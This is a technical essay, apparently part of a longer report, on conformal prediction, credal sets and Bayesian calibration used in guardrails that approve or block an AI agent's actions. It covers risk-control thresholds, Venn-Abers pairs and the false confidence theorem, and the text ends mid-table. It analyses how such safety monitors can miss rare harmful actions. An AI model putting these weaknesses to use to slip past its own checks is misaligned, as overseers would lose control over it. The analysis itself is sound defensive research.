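In 2005 Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer described the general method in a book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, adapted it to any Bayesian prediction. The title combines "frequentist" and "Bayesian" and honours Don Fraser, who had argued that calling a statement probable is misrepresentation if it lacks the matching long-run reliability. Wasserman's procedure tries out each possible value of the next outcome in turn:

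1. Add the candidate value to the data and compute the posterior predictive density.
2. Evaluate that density at every data point, including the candidate.
3. Find the proportion of points whose density is no higher than the candidate's, and keep the candidate if that proportion is at least α.

The kept values form a region with coverage of at least 1 − α. As with other conformal wrappers, a bad prior or model affects only the region's size. The guarantee can be uninformative when data are scarce. With two past observations, the proportion in the third step is always at least one third, so at α = 5% the procedure keeps every value.

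A more flexible Bayesian model is not a reliable substitute for calibration. Wasserman considers estimating an entire distribution with a Dirichlet process, a standard prior that does not restrict the distribution to a particular family. The worst-case coverage of the resulting 95% bands is generally zero, whereas a simple frequentist band has at least 95% coverage for every distribution.

These proposals used models with exact formulas. Fong and Holmes later extended the approach to other Bayesian models by reweighting samples from the posterior.

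### Acting on a wrapped prediction

A Bayesian may object that acting on a conformal region is incoherent, because the region does not come from conditioning on the data. Datta and colleagues make this objection precise by relating conformal prediction to an older rule. Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1939 that, given two observations, the third is equally likely to fall below both, between them or above both. Bruce Hill extended the rule to n observations, with the next equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 gaps around them. Conformal coverage also relies on the next observation being equally likely to take any rank.

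Datta and colleagues prove that if somebody treats these ranks as beliefs and updates them after every observation, no ordinary probability distribution over an endless exchangeable sequence could produce all of those beliefs. The beliefs can also violate a basic consistency requirement. A person would violate it by giving rain a probability of 40% while expecting to raise it to at least 50% whatever the barometer showed. A bookmaker could exploit such beliefs with a collection of bets, possibly an infinite one, that is sure to win.

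A conformal region by itself doesn't assign these probabilities. The objection is therefore strongest against an agent that converts wrapped predictions into probabilities and uses them to plan several steps ahead, and weaker against the arrangement Datta and colleagues recommend, which applies the wrapper only as the last step.

Another complaint is about choosing an error rate in advance. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Dawid calls this a "pretty stupid way" to choose between statistical tests. A Bayesian would base the decision on the losses. If losing customer records is 200 times as bad as blocking a deletion, it is better to block whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.5%. A wrapper's 90% or 95% coverage level does not come from such a calculation. Operators can choose a stricter level when mistakes are more serious, but coverage measures only how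 often misses occur, regardless of how bad they are.

### One number for one decision

A company about to lose its only copy of its records may take little comfort in a procedure that works 95% of the time. A guardrail might check 100,000 proposals, so the repetitions that the 95% refers to are at least partly real. But some harms would end the series, so no later successes could make up for them.

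A posterior probability refers to the action at hand, but it may be as wrong as the 0.6% that the one-rate model gives for an unusual action. Fong and Holmes recommend using both Bayesian and conformal intervals because the two are answers to different questions. They add that experience can in principle refute a frequentist claim but not a subjective Bayesian prediction.

Somebody who has to approve or block an action still needs one number. If that number is a limit on severity, they can use the larger of the two limits. Suppose the conformal limit on an outage is 17 minutes at the 90% level, and the posterior predictive gives a 90% probability of at most 25 minutes. The 25-minute limit then has at least 90% coverage on average, and the model also gives a 90% probability that this outage will stay within it. Using the larger limit makes the decision more cautious. If the model is wrong,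 only the average guarantee remains.

This doesn't work for the probability of a harm that either happens or does not, because a conformal set of possible outcomes is not a probability. To weigh that harm against the downsides of blocking the action, the decision-maker needs a probability that the action will cause it, such as the posterior predictive or the upper probability from a credal set. Calibration then helps the decision-maker judge whether to trust that probability. Fong and Holmes suggest treating a gap between the Bayesian and conformal intervals as an informal sign of a problem with the model. If the gap is large, the operators could block the action until they improve the model.

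The philosophical argument justifies such a check, because Dawid's theorem shows that a model's confidence in its own calibration is no evidence that it is calibrated. The argument cannot establish how large the calibration error is, or which cases to group together when checking for it. For instance, no principle of coherence or calibration implies that the operators in the running example should examine unusual actions separately.

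## The coverage theorem for a calibrated posterior, and what it says about harm

A conformal wrapper guarantees a coverage rate even when operators do not know how large their model's calibration error is or where it lies. The proof is a counting argument that does not use the posterior, so the guarantee holds even if the posterior is wrong. For the same reason, the guarantee gives little information about any one action.

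### Proof by ranks

Suppose the server company wants its outage limit to fail at most 5% of the time instead of 10%. With the same 99 calibration scores (actual outage minus forecast), the threshold is now the 95th smallest score, and the limit holds for the next action if that action's score is no higher than the threshold.

1. The same fixed formula produces all 100 scores, including the new one. If the 100 actions are exchangeable, their scores are too.
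2. Leaving ties aside, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The probability of a rank of 95 or lower is 95/100.
3. The new score has such a rank exactly when it is below the 95th smallest of the 99 old scores. If it is below, at most 94 old scores are smaller than it, and if it is above, at least 95 are.

The limit therefore holds with probability 95%. With n calibration scores, the threshold is the kth smallest, where

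k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. Coverage is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos and Bates add that, without ties, it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the wrapper is only slightly more cautious than the user asked. Ties can only raise coverage. With fewer than 19 scores and a 5% error rate, k is larger than n. No old score is then high enough to serve as the threshold, and the limit has to be infinite.

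Deliu and Liseo's definition requires coverage of at least 1 − α for every distribution that might generate the data. This coverage is averaged over both the calibration data and the new action, so for one particular set of 99 scores, long-run coverage may be somewhat above or below 95%.

### Split and full conformal prediction

The first step of the proof fails if the company computes the old scores on the model's own training data. A model usually fits those cases better than new ones, so the old scores would be too low. Split conformal prediction avoids this by fixing the model before calibrating it on separate records. With 199 records, the company could train the model on 100 and calibrate it on the other 99.

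Full conformal prediction uses every record for both fitting and calibration. As in Wasserman's procedure, the company refits the model with each candidate outcome added to the records, and keeps the candidates whose scores are not among the worst. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee depends only on what happens when the candidate is the true outcome. In that case the refit treats the new action exactly like the old ones. If the score does not depend on the order of the data, all the scores are exchangeable and the true outcome is in the set with probability at least 1 − α. The refits for false candidates affect only the size of the set.

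The obvious drawback is the refitting. For an outage measured in minutes, the company might try a grid of 100 values, which takes 100 refits for each proposed action and makes coverage approximate between grid points. If the outcome is either harm or no harm, two refits are enough and the grid causes no error. Symmetry is also easy to break by accident. In Fong and Holmes's example, an analyst tunes a model setting on the past data alone and then runs the full procedure with it. The guarantee no longer holds because the new case had no part in the tuning.

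### Conformal Bayes

A Bayesian model can avoid the refits. Let θ be one setting of the model's parameters, or one hypothesis, and let f_θ(y | x) be the probability (or, for a continuous outcome, the density) it assigns to outcome y in situation x. Fong and Holmes use the posterior predictive as the conformity score,

σᵢ = p(Yᵢ | Xᵢ, Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁),

where each Z is a case, consisting of a situation X and an outcome Y, and the last case contains the candidate outcome. A high score means a good fit. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of f_θ(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) over all n + 1 cases. A product is the same in any order, so the score is symmetric, as full conformal prediction requires.

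The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw T samples of θ from the posterior given the n past cases. This happens only once.
2. For a candidate outcome y, give each sample the weight f_θ(y | Xₙ₊₁), and rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. For each case i, estimate σᵢ as the weighted average of f_θ(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) over the samples.
4. Keep y if more than a fraction α of the n + 1 scores are no higher than the candidate's own.

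Fong and Holmes call the reweighting add-one-in importance sampling, where importance sampling means using samples from one distribution to represent another. The reweighting works because adding a case to the data multiplies the posterior by the probability of that case and rescales the result.

After ten harmless deletions, about 894 of 1,000 posterior samples follow the hypothesis that deletions have a 1% harm rate, and 106 follow the hypothesis that the rate is 20%. If the candidate outcome is harm, the procedure weights each sample by its harm rate, which raises the 20% hypothesis's share from 11% to 70%. The reweighted model gives harm a probability of 14% and no harm 86%, so the ten past deletions score 0.86 each and the candidate scores 0.14. Only one of the eleven scores, the candidate's own, is that low. Since 1/11 is about 9%, the procedure keeps harm in the set at α = 5% and drops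 it at α = 10%.

For each new action, the method needs T × (n + G) evaluations of f_θ, where G is the number of candidates. The total work is proportional to G × T × n. With 99 past actions, 4,000 samples and 100 candidates, this means about 800,000 evaluations and 40 million multiplications, with no refitting.

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when a few samples carry nearly all the weight. Fong and Holmes argue that this is less of a danger here than in leave-one-out cross-validation, a common check that removes a case instead of adding one. Adding a case uses weights of f_θ, which are usually bounded, while removing one uses weights of 1/f_θ, which become huge when f_θ is close to zero. Fong and Holmes found the weights stable in their experiments, but they recommend extra checks and smoothing for models with very many parameters.

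The samples come from a posterior fitted without the new case, and reweighting them makes the score symmetric only to the extent that they represent that posterior accurately. Fong and Holmes therefore state their guarantee up to Monte Carlo error, which comes from using a finite number of samples. If a network supplied an approximate posterior instead, drawing more samples would not remove the network's error. Neither error affects the split version's guarantee, because it holds for any score fixed before calibration.

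### The smallest valid set

Coverage holds even if the model is wrong, but a good model makes the sets smaller. Hoff (2021) proved in *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control* that ranking outcomes by posterior predictive density gives the smallest sets on average. The average is over possible data and the prior, so the result is useful when the prior gives most weight to distributions close to the true one.

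The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that the model does not rule out any region of possible data. Hoff compares only sets that have the same coverage under every distribution. The theorem does not exclude the possibility that a set that covers more often than necessary under some distributions is smaller on average, although it does apply to all conformal sets with a constant coverage rate at least as high. Hoff's score also leaves out the case it is scoring, while Fong and Holmes's includes it, so the theorem applies to a close relative of their algorithm. Bhagwat, Jiang and Kong (2025), in *CBMA*, summarize the result as optimality among all valid sets when the model is correct, which is broader than what Hoff proved.

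A model that allows only normal distributions still has exact coverage when the data follow some other continuous distribution, but its prediction sets may then be large. In a related example with two normally distributed outcomes, Hoff found that a strong prior reduced the prediction region to nearly half its usual area when the data agreed with the prior. The region grew as the data moved away from the prior.

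Bhagwat and colleagues try to reduce the dependence on one model by averaging the scores of several, weighted by the models' posterior probabilities. This does not affect coverage, and if the true model is one of the candidates, the sets approach the optimal size as data accumulate. The theorems of Bengio and colleagues require the same condition for their harm bounds to be valid, whereas a conformal set requires it only to be small.

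### A set that leaves out harm

None of this yet concerns H, the harmful event that a guardrail is supposed to prevent. The simplest way to use a conformal set is to approve an action only if the set contains "no harm" and nothing else. The guarantee is then

P(harm occurs and the set leaves it out) ≤ α,

averaged over the calibration data and over new actions of every kind. It limits how often two things happen together. The probability of harm among the approved actions can be as high as α divided by the fraction of actions approved. If α is 5% and the guardrail approves a tenth of all proposals, up to half of the approved actions could be harmful.

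In the deletion example, 19 harmless deletions in a row are enough to remove harm from the 95% set, for any model that assigns harm a lower probability than no harm. If deletions actually cause harm 6% of the time, there is a 31% chance of such a run, and the twentieth deletion is as likely to cause harm as the first. The guarantee still holds, because such a run is followed by a harmful twentieth deletion only about 2% of the time.

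### A limit on severity

For harm that comes in degrees, the company can calibrate an upper limit. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method that starts from a model's own estimated interval and adapts easily to a one-sided limit. The score is the actual outage length minus the 95% limit from the model's posterior predictive for that action. If the 95th smallest of 99 scores is 4 minutes and the model's limit for the next action is 21 minutes, the calibrated limit is 25 minutes. If the model had been too cautious, the 95th smallest score would have been negative and calibration would have lowered the limit.

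The outage stays within the calculated limit with probability at least 95%, again averaged over the calibration data and all kinds of action. This guarantee bounds how often outages exceed the limit but not by how much, so an outage that exceeds the 25-minute limit could last 26 minutes or a month. It also doesn't cap the risk for this particular action at 5%, because the chance of exceeding the limit could be 60% for one action and almost zero for the many others in the average.

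### A threshold that limits average harm

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the coverage theorem from misses to losses of any size up to a maximum B. The loss depends on a setting λ, with higher values being more cautious, and must never increase as λ increases. Writing Lᵢ(λ) for the loss in calibration case i, the method chooses the least cautious λ that satisfies

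(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss in the next case is then at most α, averaged over the calibration data and the new case. If all n + 1 losses were known, we could choose the least cautious setting at which their average was at most α. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is at most α. In practice the new loss is unknown, so the method uses the maximum, B, in its place. The setting it chooses is therefore at least as cautious, so the loss cannot be higher.

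*CORA* (2026) uses this method as a guardrail for agents that operate mobile apps. A model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the agent carries it out only if the score is at or below a threshold. The loss is 1 if a harmful action is carried out and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 0.5%, the method picks the highest threshold that would have let through at most four harmful actions, because (4 + 1)/1,000 is 0.5%. The calibration data must record whether each action would have been harmful if carried out, including actions the guardrail would block.

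The paper interprets a 1% target to mean that, on average, at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But its formula also counts blocked proposals in the denominator. If the agent carries out only a fifth of its proposals, the target allows up to 5% of the actions it carries out to be harmful.

The loss can also measure severity, but it must have a maximum, B, and a higher maximum requires more calibration cases. If B is 10,000 times the target average loss, B/(n + 1) alone exceeds the target until n, the number of calibration cases, reaches 9,999.

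The rule that more caution never increases the loss is natural as long as blocking is harmless. It fails if, for example, blocking a security update leaves the servers open to attack. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this works well only if the rule nearly holds already. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two steps, showing first that a loss that never increases with caution makes the method stable, and then that stability gives the guarantee. Stability means roughly that leaving out one case does not lead to a worse result. Other stable methods can therefore have guarantees too.

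A guarantee that holds on average over calibration datasets can hold even if some unlucky datasets produce too lax a threshold. A stricter guarantee keeps the risk below α with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) aims for this stricter guarantee with guardrails that consist of a general-purpose language model and a set of instructions. When such a guardrail has no score to compare with a threshold, the method certifies the instructions.

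The designer also chooses what counts as one case. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole episode as one case and counts all the harm up to the point where the guardrail stops the agent. This accounts for small risks that add up over many steps, as in the exploding bandit, but it requires exchangeable episodes. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) instead divides a single command into fields and sets a separate threshold and risk limit for each kind of field. For example, text from an untrusted source may be acceptable in the body of an email but should never determine the recipient. If one guarantee covered the whole command, many harmless fields could hide failures in a rare dangerous one.

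### A pair of probabilities

None of these three designs gives a probability of harm for the proposed action, but the method in *Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) gives two. It starts from any model that gives cases a risk score, and converts the scores into probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits observed frequencies under the single constraint that a higher score never gets a lower probability. The method first adds the proposed action to the data, labelled harmless, and the fit gives it a probability of harm, p₀. It then changes the label to harmful and refits, which gives a higher probability, p₁.

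If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, one of the two numbers is perfectly calibrated. For instance, among all cases in which that number is 30%, harm occurs exactly 30% of the time, averaged over the calibration data and the new case. The calibrated number is p₁ if harm occurs and p₀ if it does not, so we can't know which it is until we see the outcome. Calibration also implies that the overall harm rate lies between the average p₀ and the average p₁.

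The gap between p₀ and p₁ reflects only how much one unknown outcome would change the fit, whereas the spread of a credal set reflects disagreement between hypotheses. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) nevertheless interprets the pair as the lower and upper probability of a credal set, which it resembles. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the interval as "guaranteed to contain the true probability". If that means the probability for the case at hand, an example from Vovk and Petej refutes it. Suppose a method ignores everything about the new case and, after k harms in n cases, returns k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1). This pair satisfies the theorem, although it is the same for a routine backup and for an attempt to erase the disks. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025)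 extends the method to other kinds of loss and claims only that the set contains a marginally calibrated prediction.

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* also merges the pair into one number, p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). After ten harmless deletions, the method that ignores the details gives 0 and 1/11, which merge into 1/12, or about 8%. Vovk and Petej prefer to keep both numbers, because the gap between them indicates how uncertain the prediction is. A cautious guardrail would use p₁. Since p₁ is the calibrated number whenever harm occurs, a guardrail that approves an action only if p₁ is at most 1% approves harmful actions in at most 1% of all proposals. Like the other guarantees, this one is an average over all kinds of proposals.

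### One unusual action under all four designs

In the running example, unusual actions make up 1% of proposals and cause harm half the time. Suppose the company calibrates each design on 99,999 past actions, 1,000 of them unusual. The unusual actions caused 500 harms and the routine ones 99, and each harm destroyed 1,000 records. All four designs use a 1% level. The table compares their output for an unusual action under two world models, one that predicts a 0.6% harm rate for every action and one that correctly predicts 0.1% for routine actions and 50% for unusual ones.

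| Design | Model with one harm rate | Model with the two correct rates |
|---|---|---|
| Set of outcomes | "No harm" only: approve | Both outcomes: block |
| Limit on severity | No records lost | At most 1,000 records lost |
| Risk control | Approve | Approve |
| Venn-Abers pair | 0.599% and 0.600%: approve | 49.95% and 50.05%: block |

The guarantees hold in every cell. With the one-rate model, the set that always excludes harm has 99.4% coverage, above the guaranteed 99%, but it fails for half of the unusual actions. The Venn-Abers interval is extremely narrow and misses the true probability by 49 percentage points.

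Risk control approves the unusual action even with the correct model. The harm rate across all proposals is about 0.6%, below the 1% target, so the method picks a threshold that approves every action. With a 0.5% target, it would block only the unusual actions under the correct model, but it would block every action under the one-rate model, because that model gives them all the same score. At a 2% error rate, the correct model's set of outcomes for an unusual action is empty, so a guardrail that checked only whether the set contained harm would approve the action.

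Lowering the overall target is an inefficient way to protect against a rare danger. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* shows that the target has to shrink in proportion to the dangerous kind's share of proposals. To guarantee that no more than 1% of unusual proposals end in harm, the company would need an overall target of 0.01%. Routine actions alone exceed that target, causing harm in 0.099% of all proposals, so the guardrail would also block routine actions, even with the correct model.

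## Theorems that join credal sets and conformal prediction

An upper probability of harm applies to one proposed action, but it is valid only if the credal set contains the true distribution. A conformal guarantee holds without a correct model, though only on average. Several theorems combine credal sets with conformal calibration, and they differ mainly in what the calibration data must contain and whether the guarantee concerns a distribution or an outcome.

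### Calibrating the credal set itself

The most direct method treats whole distributions as the things to predict. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, assume that each calibration case comes with its true distribution over the possible outcomes, instead of the one outcome that occurred. A model predicts a distribution for each case, and the score is the distance between the predicted distribution and the true one. The usual ranking of scores gives a threshold. The credal set for a new case then contains every distribution within that distance of the model's prediction, and

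P(p ∈ Q(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where p is the true distribution for the new case and Q(X) is its credal set. The proof is the same counting argument as for ordinary conformal sets.

For a harm check, p is one number, the action's probability of harm. Suppose the company knew this number for all its past actions and used them to calibrate the one-rate model of the running example. The model predicts 0.6% for every action, so it is wrong by 0.5 percentage points for a routine action and by 49.4 points for an unusual one. The guarantee holds at both the 95% and 99.5% levels. At 95%, the threshold is 0.5 points, because about 99% of the scores have that value. Every action then gets a credal set from 0.1% to 1.1%, which contains the true probability for every routine action but no unusual one. At 99.5%, the threshold rises to 49.4 points, and every action gets an upper probability of 50%, even a routine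 backup.

Labels of this kind are scarce, and Javanmardi and colleagues concede that the assumption of known distributions "will rarely hold true in practice". The usual substitute is the distribution of annotators' votes. The researchers tested the method on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which 100 people each judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They used 500 of the 3,113 pairs for calibration and 500 for testing. Over ten random splits, the credal sets contained the distribution of votes at roughly the guaranteed rate or higher.

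Votes measure how much readers disagree, not the chance that an action destroys data. A command on a live server runs once and either causes harm or does not. The company could run each command many times on a copy of its servers and count how often it causes harm, but the copy might lack the fault that makes the command dangerous.

When labels are noisy, the theorem guarantees coverage of the noisy distribution rather than the true one. If the noise changes a score by less than ε in all but a fraction δ of cases, Javanmardi and colleagues restore the guarantee by calibrating at the stricter error rate (α − δ)/(1 − δ) and adding ε to the threshold. They regard choosing ε and δ as an open problem in general. In their simulations, the sets covered the true distributions in almost all settings, even when each label was a single random outcome, but the sets were larger when there were fewer draws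 per label.

### Conformal prediction as an imprecise model

Conformal prediction can also produce a credal set from ordinary outcomes. Leonardo Cella and Ryan Martin showed how in papers of 2021 and 2022. Full conformal prediction compares α with the proportion of cases that fit no better than a candidate outcome. Cella and Martin interpret that proportion itself as the outcome's plausibility, π(y). The upper probability of an event A is the plausibility of its most plausible outcome:

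upper probability of A = max π(y), over all outcomes y in A.

This construction requires at least one outcome to have a plausibility of 1. If none does, the highest value is raised to 1. The credal set contains every distribution that gives no event more than its upper probability. An event's lower probability is the least that any distribution in the set gives it, which equals one minus the upper probability of its complement.

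Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, work through an example with three outcomes that occurred 20, 30 and 50 times. On the servers, these could be 20 actions that lost data, 30 that caused an outage and 50 that did no damage. An outcome's strangeness score is one minus its past frequency, which gives 0.8 for data loss, 0.7 for an outage and 0.5 for no damage. If the next action loses data, 21 of the 101 scores, counting its own, are at least 0.8, so the plausibility of data loss is 21/101. The plausibility of an outage is 51/101, because the 20 data losses have higher scores and also count, and the plausibility of no damage is 1.

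| Event | Past frequency | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss | 20% | 0 | 20.8% |
| Outage | 30% | 0 | 50.5% |
| No damage | 50% | 49.5% | 100% |
| Data loss or outage | 50% | 0 | 50.5% |
| Data loss or no damage | 70% | 49.5% | 100% |
| Outage or no damage | 80% | 79.2% | 100% |

Caprio and colleagues prove that the conformal set is the credal set's imprecise highest-density region, the smallest set of outcomes to which every distribution in the credal set gives a probability of at least 1 − α. A set of outcomes has a lower probability of at least 1 − α exactly when every outcome it leaves out has a plausibility of at most α. The smallest such set therefore leaves out all the outcomes with a plausibility of at most α, which is the conformal rule. At α = 25%, the rule drops data loss and keeps the other two outcomes, whose joint lower probability is 79.2%.

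Therefore, for every α, at most a fraction α of all cases both have an upper probability of harm of α or less and end in harm. This fraction is an average over the calibration data and new actions.

Caprio and colleagues also conclude, in passing, that the credal set contains the true distribution, but this can't be right for every dataset. If the true rate of data loss were 25%, there would be a 46% chance of seeing 24 or fewer losses in 100 actions. If data loss were still the rarest outcome in such a dataset, its upper probability would be below 25%, so the set would not contain the true distribution.

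The set can also be loose. Outages occurred 30% of the time but have an upper probability of 50.5%, because the plausibility of an outage also counts the cases of data loss. The set also always contains a distribution that puts all its weight on the most plausible outcome, which here is no damage. Caprio and colleagues call this a distortion that makes it hard to learn much about the true process from the set.

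Conformal prediction can reach a usable credal set without prior information, which standard credal sets do not allow. A Bayesian who starts with every possible prior learns nothing from any finite amount of data, because some prior is always extreme enough to outweigh the data. Caprio and colleagues conjecture that conformal prediction avoids this problem because it satisfies only a weaker version of coherence.

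### From a credal set to a set of outcomes

Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* that conditional coverage follows if a credal set is certain to contain the true distribution for a particular action. In their example, the first of three labels has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.4, and the third between 0 and 0.1. A prediction set of the first two labels then contains the outcome with a probability of at least 90% in this case, not just on average.

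Their method looks for the smallest set of outcomes that reaches the required coverage under every distribution in the credal set. To make the set as small as possible, it may include an outcome at random. It chooses a probability of inclusion, bₖ, for each outcome k, and minimizes the expected size, Σ bₖ, subject to

Σ bₖ pₖ ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution p in the credal set.

This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly when the credal set has finitely many corners.

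The random step is unsuitable for a guardrail. With harm rates of 1% and 20% in the credal set and α = 5%, the method always includes "no harm" in the prediction set and includes "harm" 75% of the time. A guardrail that blocked an action only when the prediction set included "harm" would approve one deletion in four by chance, even though the upper probability of harm was 20%. Without randomization, the prediction set would include "harm" and the guardrail would block the deletion.

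If the credal sets are only known to contain the truth in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases, the guarantee weakens to the required coverage in at least that fraction of cases. Conformalized credal sets have this property, so the two methods can be combined. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, Javanmardi and colleagues built credal sets that contained the distribution of human votes 90% of the time. The resulting prediction sets had at least 90% coverage for 97% of the photographs, but they contained 6.55 of the ten classes on average. Credal sets with 80% coverage reduced this average to 1.72 classes, and 93% of the photographs had the required coverage.

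If nobody knows how often the credal set contains the true distribution, the required coverage in the linear program can be calibrated. Conformal risk control raises it until the prediction set for a new case has coverage of at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − β. This again requires calibration cases labelled with whole distributions. Javanmardi and colleagues compared this method with a version that needs only one ordinary label per case. Their credal sets came from groups of neural networks, and both 1 − α and 1 − β were 90%. The table gives the share of cases with enough coverage and, in brackets, the average number of labels in the prediction set.

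| Data | Possible labels | No calibration | Calibrated on distributions | Calibrated on single labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 52% (1.09) | 90% (1.45) | 52% (1.09) |
| ChaosNLI | 3 | 61% (2.00) | 91% (2.40) | 90% (2.35) |
| QualityMRI, medical scans | 2 | 33% (1.36) | 94% (1.93) | 77% (1.81) |

The uncalibrated sets fell far short on all three datasets, so disagreement among the networks was a poor guide to the true distribution. Calibration on distributions corrected this, but for the scans it did so by nearly always returning both labels. The last column matters most for harm, because a company's records contain single outcomes. On CIFAR-10, the uncalibrated sets already contained the recorded label 90% of the time, so calibration on those labels left the sets unchanged, and almost half the photographs still had too little coverage.

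### The false confidence theorem

These methods often give wider answers than a single posterior would. One argument for accepting the extra width comes from *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017), which examines how operators calculate the risk that two orbiting objects will collide. They collide if the distance between them at their closest approach is less than their combined radius, R. The tracking data contain random errors, which Balch and colleagues assume are normally distributed. In the simplest case, the errors have the same standard deviation, S, in both directions that matter.

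Suppose the best estimate is a direct hit. The computed probability of collision is then

1 − exp(−R² / 2S²),

which is 39% if S equals R, 12% if S is twice R and 0.5% if S is ten times R. Noisier data make the satellites look safer. The reason is that the posterior spreads over a larger area while the area that counts as a collision stays the same. When S is ten times R, the operator will always be at least 99.5% confident that there will be no collision, whatever the data show. Balch and colleagues report that ratios above ten are the rule.

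Operators can partly compensate by reacting to small probabilities. A NASA team treated any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold would catch 91% of impending head-on collisions when S is ten times R, 65% when it is twenty times R, and none when it is more than about 34 times R.

The false confidence theorem generalizes the problem. It covers any posterior that has a density with a finite peak. Pick any true parameter value, any α and any probability p below 1. There is then a false statement about the parameter that receives a posterior probability of at least 1 − α in at least a fraction p of possible datasets. The proof takes three steps:

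1. Find a height, η, that the peak of the density stays below with probability at least p.
2. Mark out a region around the true value with volume α/η. When the peak is below η, the posterior probability of this region is at most η × α/η = α.
3. The statement that the parameter lies outside the region is false, and it receives a probability of at least 1 − α.

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to one. Under this rule, any belief withheld from "collision" goes to "no collision". A credal set can give both outcomes low lower probabilities, but a very narrow one would behave almost like a single posterior. They therefore require that a false statement receive a belief of 1 − α or more with probability at most α. Confidence regions meet this requirement. If operators moved a satellite whenever the two objects'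 error regions overlapped, using regions extending four standard deviations from the centre in each direction, the collision rate would stay below 0.227%. This figure assumes normal, unbiased errors.

### Objections to the theorem

The false statement in the proof is only that the parameter lies outside some tiny region, which happens to contain the truth, so it is hardly surprising that the statement looks probable. In *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, Martin (2024) grants that the existence of such statements is in a sense obvious, and that this is partly why statisticians have largely not taken the theorem seriously. He then proves that, with normal errors and no prior information, false confidence affects the claim that a parameter lies outside a curved convex region when the true value is on the region's edge. People care about some claims of this type,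 such as "no collision". In one of his examples, the posterior probability of the false claim never falls below 60%.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept the satellite result but attribute it instead to combining a vague prior on the satellites' positions with a question about distance, a nonlinear function of position. A flat prior over a plane favours large distances, because there is more area far from a point than near it. They recommend a confidence distribution, which looks like a posterior but has correct long-run coverage by construction. In their example, the collision radius is 2, the true distance is 1.99 and the observed distance is 5, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The Bayesian 90% interval for the distance runs from 2.01 to 9.57 and narrowly excludes a collision. The confidence distribution's interval runs from 0 to 8.63,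 and it assigns 22% confidence to a collision, compared with a posterior probability of just under 5%.

An additive distribution can avoid false confidence for the question at hand, although Balch and colleagues' theorem implies that it must have false confidence for some other question. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) attributes the success to a positive probability on a single value, which an ordinary posterior density lacks. In the example, about 14% of the confidence is on a distance of exactly zero.

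Cunen and colleagues add that experienced operators know about the effect, and that they use a high computed probability to flag danger but do not treat a low one as proof of safety. A guardrail that approves an action because the computed probability of harm is low does treat it as proof of safety.

Another reply is that a prior based on real frequencies would reflect the fact that most close approaches end without a collision. The posterior would then be calibrated on average over all approaches, even if it remained too low for the few pairs on a collision course. Balch and colleagues acknowledge in a note that such a posterior might count as an ordinary frequency. The theorem also doesn't cover the countable lists of hypotheses in Bengio and colleagues' harm bounds, because the true hypothesis there has a positive probability, so the probability of a region around it can't be made negligible.

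Conformal calibration could help with the satellites, and it would not require records of collisions, which are rare. Later tracking shows where each object went, so operators could use past errors in predicted positions to set the size of the error regions. They would no longer need to assume that errors are normally distributed, but they would need past and future approaches to be exchangeable.

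### Protecting the threshold with a credal set of shifts

Credal sets can in turn protect a conformal wrapper when new cases differ from the calibration data. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) set the threshold high enough for every distribution within a chosen distance, ρ, of the one that produced the calibration scores. One distance they use is the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared difference between 1 and the ratio of the new probability to the old.

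The worst case turns out to be easy to calculate. If a threshold covers a fraction β of cases under the calibration distribution, its coverage under the worst distribution in the set is

g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)),

or zero if this is negative. To keep 95% coverage, one finds the β for which g(β) is 95% and uses that quantile of the old scores. The calculation does not depend on the model or on the shape of the scores. With n independent calibration cases, coverage falls short of the target by at most an amount proportional to 1/(n + 1), and a small adjustment removes the shortfall.

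In the running example, the mix of actions could shift while each kind of action behaves as before. Unusual actions originally make up 1% of the mix, and the table shows the distance needed to allow for different shifts from that share. The last column gives the width of a 95% interval relative to the ordinary one, if the model's errors are normally distributed.

| Unusual actions after the shift | Distance ρ | Quantile needed | Relative width |
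|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 95% | 1.00 |
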